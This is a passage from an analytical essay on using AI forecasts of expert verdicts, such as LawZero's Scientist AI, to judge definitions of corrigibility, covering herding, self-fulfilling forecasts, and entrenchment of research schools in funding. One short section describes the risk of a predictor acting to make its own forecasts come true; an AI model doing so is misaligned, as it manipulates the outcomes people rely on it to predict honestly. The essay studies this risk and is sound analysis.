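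But centralised influence can also help. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that the result depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and similarly found that centralised influence tended to help when a few first guesses were wildly too high, and otherwise to hurt. The Zurich students' first guesses at Switzerland's population density, for instance, averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. With guesses like these, giving extra weight to one randomly chosen person can beat a plain average, because that person is unlikely to be one of the few with an absurd answer.

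A panel that votes on a definition doesn't have this problem, because a yes-or-no vote can't be an extreme outlier. The case in which centralised influence helped therefore probably doesn't apply. However, all of these experiments used numerical questions with right answers, and participants saw other people's estimates, not an AI's forecast of their own verdict. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is stronger on matters of opinion. Their experiment didn't test this, but it is plausible for definitions of corrigibility, since no later measurement will show that a researcher who went along with the others was wrong.

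### Several forecasts that would all come true

Herding also makes it unclear what the right forecast is. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues studied forecasts that affect their own outcomes, under the name performative prediction. A forecast q of a panel's verdict is self-consistent if it is still right after people have reacted to it:

q = P(yes | do(publish q)).

Suppose each of the fifteen members has a 50% chance of voting yes. Six of them will follow any forecast of at least 90% or at most 10%, and ignore anything in between. If the organiser publishes 50%, nobody defers and the chance of a yes majority is 50%. If the organiser publishes 98%, the six vote yes, only two more votes are needed from the other nine, and the chance of a yes majority is 98%. Likewise, a forecast of 2% would be correct. All three forecasts would pass an audit, although the definition and the members' private opinions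 are the same each time.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with even more self-consistent forecasts, in which a point moves left or right along a line. If the published forecast gives a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the point will move right, it moves right with that probability, so every forecast in that range is correct.

There may also be no forecast that stays accurate once researchers see it. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more leads critics to search harder for flaws, which lowers the chance of endorsement to 30%, while a lower forecast leads them to search less, which raises it to 70%. Any forecast the organiser publishes will then be wrong by at least 20 percentage points.

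Scientist AI deals with this by separating the prediction from the decision to publish it. The predictor estimates, for example, how likely a yes would be if the published forecast were 98%. The danger is that a predictor will act to make its own forecasts come true, which LawZero compares to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Scientist AI's predictor should have no incentive to do this, because the effects of its forecasts play no part in its training.

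The scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, selects which forecast to release. If several forecasts are self-consistent, it must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none is, it can release the one closest to self-consistency. It can also withhold a forecast that would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

In the panel example, 2%, 50% and 98% are all self-consistent, so the designers still need another criterion for choosing between them. A designer who wanted the best expected Brier score would choose 2% or 98%, which score about 0.02, over 50%, which scores 0.25. But those are the forecasts that cause herding. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could prefer the forecast with the lowest risk of harm, but they leave open what counts as harm, which they call a very difficult normative question. A designer who counted the loss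 of independent judgment as the harm might publish 50%, while one who most feared the endorsement of a bad definition might publish 2%. An audit would show which criterion a designer had used, but not whether it was a good one.

The organiser can avoid the choice by changing the expert question to how the panel would vote if its members had seen no forecast. This has only one answer, 50%, and publishing it doesn't make it wrong. Bengio and colleagues' harm calculation already uses as its baseline the case where no prediction is released, so their predictor is meant to handle such questions. The resolution rule would then have to limit the panel to people who haven't seen the forecast.

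### When it is reasonable to defer

A good forecast contains information, and it would be odd to tell experts never to use it. Suppose a predictor matches the independent verdict of the eleven researchers 90% of the time, and its misses have nothing to do with whether the panel is right. It then points to the right answer about the definition with probability

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.84.

A researcher who is right 70% of the time would do better to follow a forecast that is right more often. Following it makes sense for someone who has to decide whether to build on a definition and has no time to examine it, provided the predictor's accuracy was measured on panels that hadn't seen its forecasts.

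If the eleven panel members follow the same advice, each of them also becomes more accurate, but their majority is right 84% of the time instead of 92%. The forecast was valuable because it predicted independent judgments, and if every panel defers to it, there will be none left to predict. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an externality, because each person does what is best for their own accuracy, and people who come later lose the information that an independent choice would have given them.

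Whether a researcher should defer to the forecast depends partly on how others will use their answer. Someone choosing a definition for their own project can follow the forecast. A researcher should not defer when other people will treat their vote as separate evidence, or when the researcher knows of an objection that the panel hasn't heard. Researchers who have written a lot about corrigibility should be careful about feeling reassured when the forecast agrees with them, because the predictor may have learned its answer partly from their essays.

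### Keeping some verdicts independent

The simplest protection is to seal the forecast until the panel has voted. In a random audit of ten questions out of two hundred, the organiser could draw the ten in secret, publish the other 190 forecasts immediately and release the last ten after the vote, so only 5% of the forecasts would be delayed. But the published forecasts might concern similar definitions, so panel members could guess some of the sealed ones. The organiser also couldn't reliably audit the 190 later with researchers who had read them, because the forecasts might have influenced their votes. And if the predictor is available to the public, anyone can get the sealed forecasts by asking it the same questions.

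Members could also record a verdict privately, then see the forecast and decide whether to revise it. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old version of this idea. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges couldn't follow senior ones. The organiser would score the predictor on the first verdicts and could give readers both sets. This takes little extra time, and the difference between the two sets shows how much members defer. It might also identify members who hardly change their verdicts. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in how much people resist influence to improve a group's estimate. On factual questions, people who resist influence may well know more, but on definitions they may only be more attached to their own school of thought.

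Voting on a finer scale can also help. In the cascade model, a yes or no hides how sure each researcher is, but a probability of 70% or 30% would reveal what they had found. A few extra options aren't enough, and can make things worse. If researchers who are 70% sure either way must choose between 0%, 50% and 100%, and are penalised by the squared distance from the truth, they all choose 50% and nobody learns anything from their votes. The reward also matters. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any number in a range, but they still copy one another because they gain only if they get it exactly right. Percentages also don't stop members from moving their answers towards a published forecast.

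The organiser could give the panel the arguments behind the forecast without the number, much as the organisers of the Van Nostrand experiment removed forecasters' opinions from the material she received. The cascade model supports this, because a long enough sequence of people who could see all the earlier evidence, rather than only the verdicts, would eventually settle on the right answer. But a panel that receives five objections to a definition and one weak defence can guess the forecast. Asking for the best case on each side would make the forecast harder to guess, but might make a hopeless definition look respectable. And if the predictor has overlooked a flaw, fifteen people who start from its list of arguments may be more likely to overlook it too.

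None of these methods measures how much a forecast has already influenced the field. To estimate that, the organiser could randomly choose which researchers see forecasts and compare the two groups' verdicts. Suppose seeing an encouraging forecast raises the share of favourable answers from 45% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the organiser would need about 170 answers from each group, spread over several definitions. At eight hours per answer, that is roughly 2,700 hours, more than half of what a panel with 4,800 hours a year can supply. In a small field, it may also be hard to find researchers who haven't heard the forecast from a colleague.

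Unexposed panels would still be worth some of that time, because a little independent evidence can do a lot to correct a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated this in 1992 for a sequence of a thousand people who would each be right 75% of the time on their own evidence. With no outside information, the sequence settles on the right answer 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one extra piece of evidence, no more reliable than a single person's own, becomes public, and to 98% with an average of ten. An organiser who can't keep most researchers from seeing forecasts could still occasionally publish the verdict of a panel that hasn't seen them.

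## Entrenchment of established research approaches

A research approach is entrenched when it remains established because its own adherents make the judgments that decide who gets attention and money. This can happen even if every expert judges independently and the predictor forecasts their judgments perfectly. Sealing a forecast until the panel has voted therefore doesn't prevent entrenchment, though it does prevent herding.

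Suppose alignment researchers belong to two schools, A and B, whose proposals are equally good. Researchers endorse 60% of the proposals from their own school and 40% of those from the other, perhaps because they find familiar assumptions easier to accept. If most panel members belong to A, forecasters will predict more endorsements for its proposals, and the panel's votes will match those predictions.

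A funder who relied only on current opinion could make this kind of mistake with corrigibility. Alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey gave theoretical work low ratings and also doubted that their field was on track.

### A record written mostly by the majority

A predictor learns about researchers from what they publish, and a large school of thought publishes more than a small one. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* points out that AI systems for predicting discoveries or recommending research learn from a heavily filtered record, because funding decisions, career strategy and publication bias remove ideas before they reach print. These systems may also miss work that appeared in an obscure place or used unfamiliar vocabulary.

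As Wei and Zhu warned, good overall accuracy can hide such a weakness. If A's members cast 80% of the votes, a predictor that gets 90% of their votes right and guesses B's at random, getting half right, would be right 82% of the time.

The predictor could also be right for reasons unrelated to quality. In one of Khosrowi's examples, a system predicts that researchers will connect two ideas, mainly because well-connected institutions tend to explore links between their own specialities. The prediction may well come true, but this doesn't make the link worth exploring. Khosrowi warns that developers often slide from predicting research to recommending it. A funder who treats a 70% chance of endorsement as a recommendation makes the same mistake, unless there are separate reasons to trust the panel.

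Using one of the systems Khosrowi describes is close to asking an expert question. Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn had a language model generate 4,400 research ideas, which 110 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated for interest. Nearly a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Gu and Krenn then trained models to predict the ratings when expert opinions are too expensive to collect, and suggested that such methods might be useful to funding agencies. But people usually become group leaders because earlier reviewers liked their approach, so their interest is a slightly worrying target for a system meant to find neglected ideas.

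### Who counts as an expert

The resolution rule for the corrigibility example admits only people with at least two papers or essays on the subject. This is a sensible way to find informed people, but it excludes anyone who read the literature, decided the question was badly posed and moved on to other work. It also favours schools of thought whose members publish often.

Suppose 80% of the eligible researchers belong to A. A random panel of fifteen will have, on average, twelve members from A and three from B, and B will have a majority on fewer than one panel in 200. On a panel with twelve members from A and three from B, the average member endorses 56% of A's proposals and 44% of B's. But a proposal from A has a 68% chance of being endorsed by most of the panel, compared with 32% for a proposal from B, because a majority vote magnifies small differences in opinion.

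Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that people will mistake AI judgments for neutral ones. One role that scientists imagine for AI, which Messeri and Crockett call the Arbiter, is to evaluate papers and proposals faster and with less bias than human reviewers. They argue that this invites an "illusion of objectivity", in which scientists believe that a tool has no standpoint when it reflects the standpoints of its developers and training data. Questions about expert judgment are better than most in this respect because they specify the panel whose opinion is being predicted, but this advantage is lost if a funder sees only the resulting numbers.

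Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are considering every hypothesis but are considering only those that suit their AI tools. For example, someone might generate a thousand definitions of corrigibility, all of them lists of conditions on a utility function, and think the search was thorough. That search would have missed Thornley's agents, whose preferences an ordinary utility function doesn't describe. Messeri and Crockett argue that this illusion can occur but don't measure how often it does, and they don't oppose using AI in research.

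### When money follows the forecast

Forecasts used to screen proposals also affect who stays in the field, and so who sits on later panels. Suppose that school A starts with 60% of researchers and that every researcher submits one proposal per round. For each proposal, the predictor estimates the probability that most of a random fifteen-member panel would endorse it, and a funder divides the money in proportion to these estimates. Half of all researchers leave during each round, which might last several years. Funded projects train the replacements, so each school's share of newcomers matches its share of the money.

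If *a* is A's share of researchers, a random panel member endorses one of A's proposals with probability

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a,

and one of B's with probability 0.6 − 0.2a. At the start, these are 0.52 and 0.48, which give a 56% chance of a majority for A's proposals and 44% for B's. A's share of the money is therefore

(0.6 × 0.56) / (0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44) = 0.66.

Half of the researchers are new by the end of the round, so A's share of the field rises from 60% to 63%, halfway to 66%. The same calculation then applies to the next round, starting from 63%.

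| Rounds completed | A's share of researchers | Forecast for A's proposals | Forecast for B's proposals | A's share of the next round's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 66% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 86% |
| 6 | 85% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 94% |
| 8 | 93% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 97% |

All of these forecasts are exactly right, and no one has copied anyone else. B's proposals are as good in the last row as in the first, but fewer people are left who would vote for them.

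The speed of entrenchment depends on how the funder uses the predictor. If the funder allocates money by the expected share of favourable votes, rather than the chance of a majority, A has only 70% of researchers after eight rounds. If the funder supports only the proposals with the highest forecasts, B gets nothing even in the first round, and A has 95% of researchers after three.

The model assumes that neither school is better. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) analyses a similar process in which one school is better. In its model, established scientists train students who share their views, and a randomly chosen established scientist decides whether each student gets a permanent post. Students from the better school tend to do better work, but evaluators somewhat favour their own school.

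Let α be the probability that an unbiased evaluator would reject a candidate from the better school, and β the probability that they would accept one from the worse school. Favouritism raises or lowers these probabilities by a proportion ε. The better school then dies out if its initial share of established scientists is below

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))].

For example, suppose that unbiased evaluators would accept 50% of candidates from the better school and 48% from the worse one, and that ε is 0.1. The better school then needs to start with about 40% of established scientists to survive. If unbiased evaluators would accept only 40% of the worse school's candidates, the formula gives a negative number, which means the better school wins no matter how few adherents it starts with. The better school also always wins if there is no favouritism.

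A little favouritism does the most damage where good work is hard to distinguish from bad, as seems to be the case with conceptual alignment questions. Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that this helps explain why doctors kept using bloodletting in the nineteenth century. Their model assumes that scientists never change their minds, but alignment researchers sometimes do, as Harms did about the formula for corrigibility.

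### Evidence from other sciences

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by comparing the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

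After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published 8.6% more. The additional papers came mostly from people who had been working in other areas. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling grants or journals themselves. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. A published forecast that a panel would reject an idea could similarly discourage some people from applying for funding. A star's collaborators may also have kept outsiders away after the star's death. In the fields of the most eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14% where few of the star's collaborators had served on government grant panels. It didn't rise where more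 of them had, though that estimate is imprecise.

This is good evidence that established scientists can affect which ideas get explored, but it doesn't show that the effect is harmful overall. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that gatekeeping can help a young field build on shared assumptions, and this might be true of alignment.

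Large fields may become entrenched even without powerful individuals. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. The ranking of a field's fifty most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields, with a correlation between consecutive years of 0.25 in fields that publish 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that publish 100,000. The share of new papers that disrupt earlier work, meaning that later papers tend to cite them instead of the work they built on, falls from 49% in the smaller fields to 13% in the larger ones.

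Chu and Evans can't rule out other causes, but they suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know. Corrigibility research is a far smaller field than those they studied. But if AI systems start to produce thousands of corrigibility proposals, its readers will be overloaded too, and they will be tempted to use forecasts of experts' judgments to choose what to read.

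Studies of peer review have more mixed results. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports on 1,008 articles submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. On average, the accepted articles had more citations. Some of the 757 collected more citations than any accepted article, but there were twelve times as many of them, which made this more likely.

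Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study of economics journals in which David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that, even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations. But the people citing these papers belong to the same community as the reviewers, so the result could reflect shared taste as well as quality.

### Does AI narrow research?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI's effect on the range of research, covering 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers are close together. Samples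 of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of papers that didn't. Follow-on engagement between scientists was also 22% lower.

Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, but not noticeably in areas with more funding or more important earlier results. A predictor of expert opinion might similarly be most useful to schools of thought that have written a lot. But the study is only indirect evidence about such predictors. Most of the papers used older AI techniques to analyse data, the results for generative AI are preliminary, and the study did not randomly assign scientists to use AI.

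In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) studied over a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they measured by combining novelty with citations. They also cite evidence that AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health are more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research.

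These findings are compatible because many papers can each combine ideas that nobody had combined before and still cluster around the same few subjects. A funder who checks only whether each proposal is novel could therefore miss that the whole portfolio is narrowing.

### Helping an unpopular idea

A predictor could also work against entrenchment. With separate forecasts for each school, a funder might learn that a proposal would probably persuade 90% of school B's researchers and 35% of school A's. A panel of twelve researchers from A and three from B would probably reject the proposal, but the forecasts would give the funder a reason to find out why B's researchers would support it.

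With an informed-expert condition, the funder could also look for proposals that experts have a 10% chance of endorsing today and a 40% chance of endorsing after a week's study. An ordinary grant panel rarely discovers these because it rejects them after a first reading. The funder would still miss ideas whose merits the panel would never recognise.

Scientist AI isn't meant to take the consensus as true, so it could also estimate whether a definition is adequate, separately from whether experts would endorse it. If it gave a definition a 60% chance of being adequate and only a 10% chance of endorsement, that definition would be worth reading. A similar approach has had some success where experiments can check the result. Khosrowi describes a system by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans that looks for promising hypotheses in materials science and medicine that researchers are unlikely to think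 of, given their expertise and contacts. Sourati and Evans report that these "alien" hypotheses outperform published discoveries. We should expect less from the method on definitions of corrigibility, because there are few observations to weigh.

Forecasts might help outsiders too. *The truth about getting published in science*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, describes an analysis of submissions to *Science* and a sister journal. Acceptance rates varied considerably with authors' status, team size and research topic, and editors rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* before outside review. A funder could use a predictor to forecast how a panel would judge a proposal if the panel didn't know who wrote it. The style or citations might still reveal the author to the predictor, but they often reveal the author to human reviewers too.

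It would be unfair to compare a predictor with an ideal reviewer, because existing human methods are not ideal either. Grant panels consist largely of people who succeeded under earlier panels, and a survey of a field gives the most weight to the majority's opinion. Khosrowi considers the objection that AI systems therefore raise no new problem, and replies that automation standardises and spreads human faults.

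Suppose a proposal from B has a 30% chance of approval from each of five funders, whose panels decide independently. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five use the same predictor and reject any proposal with a forecast below 50%, the chance is zero. Inconsistency between panels gives unpopular ideas several chances at funding, even though it is usually a fault in reviewing.

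The damage would also be hard to detect. Khosrowi distinguishes five possible effects of such systems: they may speed up worthwhile research, make new worthwhile research possible, encourage worthless research, prevent worthless research, or prevent worthwhile research that people would otherwise have done. Research that is never done leaves no results to examine. As with herding, a system may also score high on accuracy only because people do what it predicts. Khosrowi therefore thinks there is not yet a good case for using these systems either more or less.

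### Reserved money, dissenters and old rejections

The most direct safeguard is to reserve some money for minority approaches. In the funding model, if from the start the funder gives a tenth of the money to whichever school is smaller and divides the rest by forecast, A's share of researchers falls from 60% to 54% over eight rounds. If the funder waits until A has 85% of researchers, A's share falls only to about 82% and stays there, because a tenth of the money is then too little to offset the votes.

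A lottery is less effective in the model. If the funder gives out a fifth of the money at random, A still has 87% of researchers after eight rounds, compared with 93% without the lottery. A's researchers also win most of the random grants, because they submit most of the proposals. The advantage of a lottery is that nobody has to decide what counts as a school. A reserve gives researchers a reason to describe a familiar idea as a new approach, and the funder may keep funding a bad approach because it is unpopular.

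Lottery grants also give the funder information it couldn't get otherwise. Some go to proposals with low forecasts, and panels can later compare the finished work with work from proposals with high forecasts. If the two are about equally good, the screening does little except choose between schools. The panels should include people from both schools and shouldn't know which projects had high forecasts.

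Putting dissenters on the panel changes its forecasts. If three of A's twelve seats go to B, the forecast for B's proposals rises from 0.32 to 0.44. With equal numbers from each school, the forecasts for both schools' proposals are 0.5, and A's share of the field stays at 60% in the model. Messeri and Crockett also recommend diverse teams, citing evidence that such teams solve problems better.

The organiser still has to decide which dissenters to include. Someone who accepts the aim of corrigibility but rejects lists of conditions on utility functions is an obvious choice. Someone who thinks AI poses no risk might reject every proposal, which wouldn't help the organiser choose among them. Giving each school equal seats also makes the panel unrepresentative of opinion in the field, so the organiser should publish each school's verdict as well as the total.

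Tests on old proposals could show whether a predictor can recognise good work that experts first dismissed. Suppose researchers collect 100 proposals that experts rejected ten years ago, five of which the field later accepted. A predictor trained only on documents from before the rejections recommends twenty of them, including four of the five. The field therefore accepted one in five of the predictor's choices, compared with one in twenty of the whole set. The test has to include proposals that the field never accepted, because otherwise a predictor that recommended everything would get a perfect score.

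Such a test is difficult to run with existing language models because their training data usually covers the later success. The test also counts an idea as a failure if nobody returned to it, although entrenchment may be why. Researchers working on corrigibility have had little time to reject an idea and then change their minds, so most examples would have to come from other fields.

Khosrowi recommends simulations and experiments that measure how AI systems change the range and originality of research. A funder could randomly choose which calls for proposals use forecasts, then compare the variety of winning projects using Hao and colleagues' measure of topic coverage. The comparison could detect a loss of variety among winners within a few years, but any effect on who joins the field, and therefore on who sits on the panels, would take much longer to appear.
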